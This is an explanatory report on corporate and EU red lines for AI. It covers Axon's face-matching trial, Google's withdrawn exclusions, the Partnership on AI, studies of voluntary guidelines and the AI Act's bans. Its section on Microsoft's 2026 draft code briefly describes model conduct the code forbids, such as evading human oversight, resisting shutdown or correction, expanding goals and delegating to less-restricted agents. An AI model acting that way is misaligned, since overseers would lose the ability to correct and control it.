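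The police body cameras scanned for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list (Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Police had flagged 6,341 of them with a caution (The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*). The trial was due to run until the end of the month, and only in daylight.

Smith had promised that Axon would not commercialise face matching for the time being. The Edmonton trial did not break that promise, since he described it as early-stage field research, not a product launch. A better test is whether the trial met the conditions the board set in 2019.

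- **Reliability.** Axon would not disclose whose face-recognition model it was using, according to the news agency UNB. Outsiders therefore could not look up how accurate that model is, or whether it performs worse on some groups, which had been the board's main concern.
- **Public consent.** The board wanted an open, democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted the technology. The province of Alberta had required its police to wear body cameras since 2023, but a decision in favour of cameras is not a decision in favour of matching faces. A former chair of the board criticised the trial for going ahead without enough public debate (Decoder.ca's *Edmonton Tests AI Body Cameras Amid Rising Privacy Concerns* (2025)).

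UNB reports that police face recognition contributed to 1,300 arrests in London in two years. This is a real benefit, though London's police mostly use cameras on vans and at fixed sites. A body camera moves with the officer, often in poor light, and the officer may have only seconds to decide whether to believe an alert.

Commercial pressure does not fully explain Axon's change of position, because its rival Motorola Solutions told reporters that it could enable the same feature but had chosen not to use it for proactive identification, "at least for now".

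Most members of the board that set the 2019 conditions had left in 2022, so the board could not object as a body. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* dates the centre's work with the board from 2019 to 2022. When advice depends on the state of the technology, someone has to decide when the conditions have been met, and by 2025 that decision was up to Axon and its customers.

### Google's four exclusions

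Google wrote its prohibitions itself. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which the company's AI helped the US military to analyse drone footage. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles that ended with four kinds of application Google would not pursue:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. If the risk was material, Google would proceed only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
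2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The heading was firm, but the items under it varied in strictness. The first left Google to weigh benefits against risks in the ordinary way. The third and fourth depended on norms that governments dispute. Only the exclusion of weapons was close to a red line, and its words "principal purpose" left room for argument. For example, the principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage is arguably to sort footage, whatever the military does with the results. Pichai also wrote that Google would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas.

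Even so, this went further on weapons than the AI HLEG's guidelines did the following April, which a Google employee helped to adopt. A company can accept a prohibition of its own and resist one in a public document without contradiction, because it can interpret its own list and, if necessary, delete it.

### A council that never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on hard questions under the principles, such as face recognition. One member, Floridi, also sat in the EU group. The council was to meet four times that year.

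One member of Google's council withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

This case is weak evidence about red lines, although critics of corporate ethics often cite it alongside Axon's. The council never gave any advice for Google to overrule, and the employees were protesting about who was on it. The case mainly shows how easily a company can end such a body. Google appointed the members without consulting its staff and dismissed them nine days later.

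### The list disappears

Google removed the four exclusions from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. The new principles have three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration) and no list of things the company will not do.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had developed quickly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology, and that there was global competition to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complex. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

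This is an argument for working with democratic armed forces, and many people find it convincing. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said he was glad about the change. But the argument addresses little of the old list. Someone who wants democracies to have better weapons has no obvious reason to drop a promise against surveillance that violates international norms. Manyika and Hassabis did not explain what was wrong with each of the four exclusions.

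In 2018 Google ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2025 it kept that phrase but moved it into a promise to use appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with those principles. Conflict with the principles changed from a reason to refuse a project to something to manage while carrying it out. The AI HLEG made a similar change when it replaced protection from surveillance with the mitigation of unjustified surveillance.

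Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch concluded more generally that voluntary principles are not an adequate substitute for binding law. Her conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on predicting what Google will work on next. Google had kept the list public for more than six years, then removed it in a day without needing anyone's permission.

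Google's removal of the exclusions is limited evidence about drafting. The exclusions survived whatever argument took place inside the company in 2018, so nobody can say that Google softened them before publication. But the later removal is unusually well documented, because both texts are public and two named executives defended the new one. The AI HLEG, by contrast, never publicly explained its change from "red lines" to "critical concerns".

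### The Partnership on AI

The closest corporate parallel to the EU group is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. It later admitted universities and campaign groups, so it had to produce texts that companies and their critics could both accept.

Rodrigo Ochigame described this process in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an essay published by The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame had been a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership on AI. The dispute concerned pretrial risk assessment, in which an algorithm estimates whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, and a judge uses the score to help decide who waits for trial in jail. A law California passed in 2018 would have replaced cash bail with a system based on such scores.

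Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. According to Ochigame, they pressed this view on the lab's leadership, but the Partnership's recommendations contradicted it, and the group eventually proposed that academic and non-profit members should leave. To explain the outcome, the essay sorts possible rules for a technology into voluntary ethics, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without much cost to profits, and restrictions or bans. Ochigame argues that companies support the first two and use talk of ethics to keep the third from being considered.

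The Partnership's April 2019 report is the best reply to this, and it is harsher than a reader of the essay might expect. It describes serious shortcomings in the tools and sets out ten requirements, most of them unmet, on issues such as bias, validity and transparency. It advises policymakers either to avoid using the tools in decisions to incarcerate people or to find ways to meet the requirements.

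Both descriptions are fair. A county that followed the report in 2019 would have had to stop using nearly every tool on the market for these decisions. But the "or" turns what Ochigame's colleagues wanted into permission to use the tools under certain conditions, and a vendor can treat the ten requirements as a list of improvements to make. Those improvements would not answer the colleagues' objection, because a score that reflects where the police have made arrests in the past will still reflect that after it is made more transparent.

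This is the corporate case that comes closest to softening during drafting. Like the story of the ultimatum in the EU group, it rests largely on the account of one disappointed participant. The report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of any particular member, so it is hard to tell which companies, if any, insisted on the alternative. Several Partnership members may simply have believed that a well-made score would lead to fewer people being jailed than a judge's intuition would, a reasonable view with some research behind it.

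Access Now left the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it supported dialogue in general but wrote that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult campaigners systematically. By then Access Now wanted an outright ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, whereas the Partnership had published a guide earlier that year to how face recognition works and what to ask about it. A defender could argue that the Partnership was founded to share good practice, so a member that wanted bans had joined the wrong body, and Access Now seems to have reached much the same conclusion.

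As a member of the AI HLEG, Access Now could hope that the European Commission would follow the guidelines with legislation. The Partnership on AI could not legislate, so a member that lost an argument there had less reason to stay.

### Microsoft's draft, before the revision

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for the behaviour of its own models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and promised a revised version towards the end of the year, so readers can still follow how the draft changes. The revised version is meant to guide the company's development of models from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Microsoft was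 not yet using the draft in training.

*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes red lines that neither users nor businesses building on the models can override. The table adds details from Woollacott and suggests the kind of edit that would weaken each rule.

| Rule in the September 2026 draft | An edit that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| No performing or assisting cyberattacks, including exploit code, intrusion procedures, target planning and evasion techniques | "Unauthorised" or "malicious" before "cyberattacks" |
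| No help with mass harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Significant" or "knowing" before "help" |
| No malicious deepfakes | Leaving each business customer to define "malicious" |
| No deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing ways of evading human oversight | "Should avoid" in place of "must not" |
| No resistance to correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people | An exception for finishing a task, or a narrower group of authorised people |

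Woollacott also lists violent and sexually explicit content among the prohibitions. Gibson omits it from the red lines, so readers would need to check the revised code to see whether that prohibition is absolute.

The draft also requires models to keep their reasoning visible and not conceal their actions. They must stay within the task an operator has set and not expand their own goals. Any AI system to which they delegate work must obey instructions to shut down and operate under limits at least as strict as theirs. Otherwise, a model that may not attack a network could delegate the attack to another model.

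Some of the edits in the table would be defensible. Security firms write exploit code to test their clients' systems, and a literal ban would make Microsoft's models useless for that work. If "unauthorised" appears in the revision, it matters who gives the authorisation. A written contract with the network's owner limits the scope in a way an outsider can check, whereas a user's own statement that the test is legitimate does not.

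Unlike the AI HLEG, Microsoft published its prohibitions before asking for comments. If a rule changes, outsiders can compare the September draft with the revision and with any submissions that become public. They will still know little about the earlier stages. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Microsoft consulted business leaders, focus groups of the public, and experts in law, ethics and other fields before it released the draft. If any of them proposed a red line that Microsoft rejected, it would have disappeared before the September draft was published.

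The subjects are also very different from those of 2018. Citizen scoring, covert identification and autonomous weapons do not appear among the red lines that Gibson and Woollacott report. Most of the reported rules protect people from a model that misbehaves or from a user who wants to commit a crime. Few of them would restrict a paying customer such as a city that wants to score its residents, as long as the model did the scoring openly and stopped when told to. Companies may find such red lines easier to accept because they rule out little ordinary business. The rules on hacking and shutdown still mattered, however, in a year when AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

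The code also doesn't cover many of the models that Microsoft's customers use. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code applies to Microsoft's own MAI models but not to those the company hosts for other developers. A customer who dislikes one of the red lines may therefore be able to rent a different model from Microsoft.

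## Studies of whether voluntary guidelines change conduct

If the AI HLEG had kept its red lines, companies and governments could still have ignored them without penalty. Whether the deletion changed anyone's conduct therefore depends partly on whether people follow voluntary texts. Nobody seems to have studied this for red lines specifically, but researchers have surveyed guidelines, run experiments on developers and managers, and scored companies on their public pledges. The results are mostly discouraging, though most concern general principles, which are easier to ignore than a ban.

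### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. They identified eleven principles across the documents. The most common were transparency, which appeared in 73 documents, and justice and fairness, which appeared in 68. No principle appeared in all 84.

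None of the eleven categories covers prohibitions, so bans are hard to find in the results. The collection includes the Universal Guidelines for AI, which ban secret profiling and general scores for citizens, and Google's principles, which contained four exclusions that the company later withdrew. A researcher who sorts by principle would probably file a ban on secret profiling under transparency, along with a company's promise to explain its algorithms better. Sorted this way, the AI HLEG's guidelines would have produced much the same results with or without red lines.

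*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines, and a later version covers 22, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. Hagendorff noted that the most common topics were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. Only the Montréal Declaration, a code from the Université de Montréal, explicitly prohibited using AI to impose a way of life on people. The comparison sorts guidelines by topic and does not count the total number of prohibitions.

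Hagendorff's review of 21 guidelines suggests how easily readers overlook a softened red line. Hagendorff did not mark the AI HLEG's guidelines as discussing military uses of AI, and wrote that none of the 21 texts dealt with machine consciousness. Both published versions of the AI HLEG's guidelines cover both subjects, though the final one mentions artificial consciousness only in a footnote. Hagendorff left out isolated mentions, which could explain the omission of the footnote but not of the discussion of weapons.

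### Few guidelines had any means of enforcement

Jobin and colleagues found it unclear who was supposed to enforce the principles. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that only ten of more than 160 guidelines had practical enforcement mechanisms. The guidelines came from the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which Haas and Gießler worked on for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. They asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. The figure dates from April 2020, when the inventory was last updated.

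Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled a larger database of 634 soft law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. About a third did, compared with roughly 6 per cent in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. The difference probably comes mostly from the definitions, since a programme can have a public mechanism for checking progress without being able to enforce anything.

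The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a newer survey of 200 guidelines. The researchers released their data, so someone could use it to count prohibitions, but they warn that their choice of languages limited the sample.

*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) looks for ethics-related statements in the files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. The researchers examined 40,079 files from 8,893 software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found such statements in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects. Like the guidelines of 2019, the statements mostly concern accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. But they mainly protect developers and maintainers, whereas public guidelines aim to protect users and society. The researchers did not test whether the agents follow the instructions, so the findings are evidence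 that ethical language has reached working software, but not that it has changed what the software does.

### The experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing association, describes its code of ethics as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". Researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether the code affects decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018).

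The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short scenarios on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

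The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars polluted less whenever their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to build software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

None of the 19 students who said afterwards that they recognised the Volkswagen story had agreed to build the software, while 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond better to infamous cases than to a code of ethics. This is weak evidence, because students who follow such news may already be more careful.

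The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about a duty to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. They note that in other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others found no effect.

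### Why this does not settle the effect of a ban

The ACM code is so general that a developer deciding how much user data to collect can read it carefully and still defend collecting more or less. The researchers also preferred scenarios on which their pilot participants had disagreed, reasoning that nobody needs a code to make an obvious choice. A ban is supposed to make the choice obvious, so testing a general code on hard dilemmas gives little evidence about the effect of a ban. The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all.

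Developers may also be the wrong people to ask. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that whether a company should build a particular tool at all is a question of business ethics that a developer or team can't settle. Most of the red lines of 2018 concerned this kind of question. A ban on citizen scoring, for example, is aimed at the ministry that orders the system and the company that bids for the contract. Programmers usually hear about the project after both have agreed to it.

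The Volkswagen scenario is some evidence on the other side. Forty per cent of the professionals were willing to write software that cheats an official test, which is about as clear a wrong as a developer is likely to meet, so one more sentence in a voluntary document might not have stopped them. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, repeat an argument by Mittelstadt that explains part of the problem. A doctor who behaves unethically can lose the licence to practise, but software developers don't need a licence, so the ACM cannot stop anyone from writing software.

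A better experiment would give some participants a general principle, others the same principle with a ban on a named practice, and others the ban with a legal penalty. It would recruit managers as well as developers. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment or directly repeated the ACM one.

### Reminders, methods and the law

A later field experiment measured actual work. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from job applications. The engineers worked under one of four conditions, assigned at random:

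1. Training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
2. Training data without this problem.
3. The unrepresentative data, with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The unrepresentative data and the reminder, with a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such samples.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Better data helped most. These results are discouraging for guidelines that merely raise awareness. They are less relevant to red lines, because removing bias takes skill, while an engineer can comply with a ban by not building the system.

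Smaller studies of companies have found much the same. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish health start-ups, where developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. One participant said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) likewise concludes that the academic debate did not yet seem to have affected the industry, but that regulation forced developers to take ethical issues into account. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) reports a more hopeful result. It evaluated a decision method from business ethics and found that developers who used it showed more responsibility, even though they did not use it out of their own motivation.

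Managers do seem to react to law. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* describes a randomised survey in which managers read about a possible general law on AI, rules from particular agencies, existing law, or data privacy law. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety and plan to use AI in fewer business processes, but none made them more concerned about lost jobs. Even a reminder of laws already in force had these effects, so managers may not have had those laws in mind. The survey had no group that read a voluntary code, so it cannot show that law works better than guidelines. Like the ACM experiment, it measured intentions rather than conduct.

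### Scoring the White House pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on whether the companies kept these commitments.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, which is modest given that two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. The whole team discussed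 the rest until it reached agreement.

On average, companies earned 53 per cent of the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent. Apple, which signed ten months after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks. The eight that do averaged 84% |
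| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 describe what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is vague, so any constructive step could earn a point |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
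| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give both figures for model weights. The figures differ only because of Palantir, which they list in the introduction among the companies with no points but give all three points in the detailed scores. Protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

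Companies did best on pledges that required little of them or helped to sell the product. But a company that missed a point may still have kept its promise. For example, it may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to publish how. The companies had promised to report publicly in only one of the eight commitments, so the scores on the other seven measure openness as much as conduct.

The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that would have tested its models anyway got the same credit as one that started because of the pledge, so the average of 53 per cent does not measure the pledge's effect. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues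 suggest this may be because the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

None of the eight commitments is a promise not to do something. The closest is a promise to publish a model's inappropriate uses, which 15 of the 16 companies kept. This shows that companies are willing to list forbidden uses, but not that they turn away customers who want one of those uses.

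Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public verification. A well-drafted red line can meet these conditions more easily than most of the White House text. It is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy", but outsiders could check Axon's promise not to sell face matching on body cameras by looking at what it sold. Checking is harder when the forbidden practice is secret, as a profiling system might be.

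### The AI HLEG's own assessment list

There is much less evidence on the AI HLEG's assessment list. Organisations can work through its questions without sending their answers to anyone, so neither the Commission nor outside researchers can easily tell how many have used the list or what they changed as a result.

*AI Ethics* (2022) mentions a survey of 249 practitioners that was based on the EU guidelines. Participants largely saw customers as the only people with a stake in AI ethics. If this is typical, it is a bad sign for the subjects that began as red lines, which mostly concern people who are not customers, such as residents scored by a city or passers-by whose faces are scanned by a camera.

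Even if the list had many users, that would not show it restrained anyone. Better evidence would be completed lists, the plans for each system before and after the list was used, and a record of the projects that organisations abandoned.

### Whether soft law works indirectly

Defenders of soft law can accept most of these findings and still argue that guidelines affect conduct indirectly. On this view, a guideline rarely changes a developer's daily work by itself, but other institutions adopt it and give it force. Carnegie Council says soft law is more effective when it has credible indirect enforcement and is perceived as legitimate, and gives stem cell research as an example.

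There are at least four routes by which this could happen, and each would leave evidence that researchers could look for.

| Route | How a voluntary ban would gain force | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A public buyer copies the ban into its contracts | Contracts from before and after the guideline, and bids rejected because of it |
| Standards | A standards body includes the ban, and customers ask for certified products | Certificates refused, or products changed to obtain one |
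| Courts | A judge treats the guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done | Judgments that rely on the guideline where existing law left the answer open |
| Later statutes | Legislators adopt the ban | Drafting records that trace the wording to the guideline |

Procurement is probably the most direct of the four, because a supplier that ignores the ban loses the sale. But few guideline drafters have tried to use it. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) reports that the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State database, or about 7 per cent. Mentioning procurement also doesn't mean that a ban was written into any contract. As for courts, Brookings notes that existing US law may already require companies to avoid negligent uses of AI that could harm the public. A judge could consult guidelines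 to decide what counts as negligent, but might reach the same verdict without them, so citations alone would be weak evidence that the guidelines had an effect.

The reply is plausible, but it makes the loss of the red lines harder to call harmless. The AI HLEG's choice of words made little difference to what companies and governments did if guidelines have no effect by any route, but it matters a great deal if guidelines work because others copy them. A city council could have copied "must not score citizens" into a contract and held its supplier to it, whereas the April 2019 text would give the council much less to enforce.

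## Which of the dropped prohibitions became law

The AI HLEG's guidelines of April 2019 list five critical concerns. By December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans one of them, citizen scoring, and part of another, automatic identification. The Act also requires disclosure of covert AI and gives the makers of the largest models duties that cover some long-term risks. It does not apply to military systems, including autonomous weapons.

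### The recommendations of June 2019

On 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines, the AI HLEG published its Policy and Investment Recommendations. According to Smuha, the group called for exploring binding regulation of the critical concerns and wanted legislators to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* counts 33 recommended actions, all addressed to policymakers.

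The Recommendations do not list forbidden uses, but they call for one ban. The first of fifteen highlights in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from ALLAI, an organisation founded by three members of the group, is "Ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals". As summarised there, the ban has no exception for consent or a legitimate purpose. The group had therefore returned to something close to the "never" it had deleted in the spring. The scope of such a ban was still unclear. One question, raised in a press report that Access Now republished as *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, was whether it would apply to insurers, creditors and social media platforms.

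The group was more cautious about surveillance. It warned governments that a pervasive AI surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", according to VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). It also wrote that people should not be "subject to unjustified personal, physical or mental tracking or identification". As in the April guidelines, the word "unjustified" leaves room for tracking that is considered justified.

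The group wanted governments to monitor and restrict weapons development. COMECE, which represents Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, adds in *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?* that the group invited military and civilian scientists to debate a possible moratorium on offensive weapons. This fell well short of a ban. The group was firmer about covert AI. It proposed requiring those who deploy a system to "disclose that in reality the system is non-human", as JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reports.

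The Recommendations also brought back the term "red lines". Another of ALLAI's highlights is "Define red lines and discuss harmful AI in dialogue with stakeholders". Members who had refused to have the term in the guidelines evidently accepted it in a second document less than three months later. But the group was now asking others to draw the lines at a later date, which is much easier to accept than a finished list.

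### Why the same members agreed to more

The decision rule cannot explain the difference, because the group adopted both documents by consensus under the same rules of procedure. The membership was also nearly the same.

Who each document was written for probably matters most. The guidelines set out what companies should do, and a company that accepted a red line in them would have looked bad if it crossed the line the following week. The Recommendations were for legislators to consider. A company representative could agree to them knowing that any law was years away and that the company would have many chances to lobby over its wording. The European Commission's mandate reinforced this difference, since it asked for voluntary guidance in the first document and policy advice in the second.

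This explains why most subjects got firmer treatment, but not why only scoring got a ban. The most likely reason is that a ban on scoring did little harm to the members' interests. In 2019, people in Europe mostly associated mass scoring with the Chinese government, and few companies in the group are likely to have planned to sell it to a European government. Companies did sell biometric recognition, and the group kept its qualifying adjective for that subject.

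Members who wanted less regulation also got something in return. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) includes a warning against "prescriptive regulation" that could stifle innovation in its summary of the Recommendations. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* applauds the call to ban scoring but complains that the Recommendations' overriding aim was to get businesses and governments to use as much AI as possible, as soon as possible. Such a bargain is easier to strike in a document with dozens of recommendations than in a short list of prohibitions, but none of the members is on record as describing one. Access Now's representative in the group, Fanny Hidvegi, still found the text unclear about red lines and enforcement.

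### The White Paper and its leaked draft

Pressure for binding rules grew quickly. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. By September the European Parliament's research service was reporting calls for binding rules on transparency and for a legal framework for face recognition (Madiega 2019, *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*).

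In January 2020 Euractiv published a leaked draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, which discussed prohibiting companies and public authorities from using face recognition in public places for three to five years. During that time, officials would work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. The drafters called the ban a far-reaching measure that might hold back the technology, and wrote that they would rather enforce the EU's existing data protection law, although many reports described the ban as planned.

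The Commission's final White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, did not mention the temporary ban. It classed remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) as high-risk in every case and announced a public debate about which circumstances, if any, could justify its use in public places. The Commission had removed an option that its own officials had already argued against, which is a smaller change than withdrawing a prohibition. The leaked draft is therefore a doubtful example of the tactic of starting with an extreme position.

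The White Paper also said it did not cover military uses of AI, so autonomous weapons were out of the legislative process more than a year before there was a bill. It appeared within von der Leyen's first 100 days, but it was a consultation document, not the legislation she had promised.

### From four bans to eight

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices:

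1. manipulating people subliminally in ways likely to harm them;
2. exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children in ways likely to harm them;
3. social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf;
4. live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

The last two dealt with subjects from the AI HLEG's list of critical concerns. A draft that leaked a week before the proposal had instead banned "indiscriminate surveillance" in general, but exempted public authorities protecting public security. It is hard to say which version was stricter, because the leaked ban covered far more technologies but the official one applied to the police.

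In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for wider bans, covering all social scoring, by companies as well as governments, and facial recognition in public places. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live identification in public. National governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the compromise of December 2023 included them. These exceptions softened the ban, but elected politicians added them openly, and anyone can compare their published positions.

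The final Act extends the scoring ban to companies and adds four prohibitions. It bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, or to build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. None of these four had its own entry among the critical concerns. In the guidelines, the AI HLEG had presented predictive policing as a dilemma that needed careful thought, and legislators banned one form of it five years later.

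### What the scoring ban covers

Article 5 bans scoring only when someone uses AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

A city that scores its residents for good citizenship and uses the scores to allocate parking permits breaks the law if it refuses someone a permit for once returning library books late, even if it published its method and offered an appeal. This is stricter than the April 2019 guidelines, under which the city could have gone ahead if it judged the scheme proportionate and fair. But it is narrower than the December 2018 sentence, under which government should never score citizens systematically, because the city may still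 calculate the scores if nothing bad follows from them. A scheme that only rewarded high scorers would be harder to judge, because a court would have to decide whether missing a reward counts as unfavourable treatment.

The Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. In one of their examples of illegal scoring, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. Ordinary credit scoring based on income and debts remains legal. That largely answers the objection from the Center for Data Innovation, which defended scoring in 2019 by pointing to credit agencies. Drafters needed a long definition and an even longer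 commentary to ban the objectionable practice without banning credit scores.

### Identification, and the exceptions for police

The ban on identification applies only to law enforcement, only in places open to the public and only in real time. Police may still use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
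- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, so the ban is complete in countries without such a law.

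These exceptions require police to convince a judge, whereas the 2019 guidelines leave an organisation to decide for itself whether its surveillance is "justified".

The ban's limited scope excludes more than its exceptions do. A shopping centre that scans every visitor's face does not break Article 5, because it is not a police force. It is instead subject to data protection law, which EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* explains prohibits processing biometric data in principle but allows it in certain circumstances. Article 5 also does not stop police from recording a demonstration and searching the footage for faces the next day. The guidelines on prohibited practices treat a short delay as real time to prevent evasion, but what counts as short still has to be decided.

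### The five concerns in December 2026

The list of red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up has never become public, so the first wording in this table comes from the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018.

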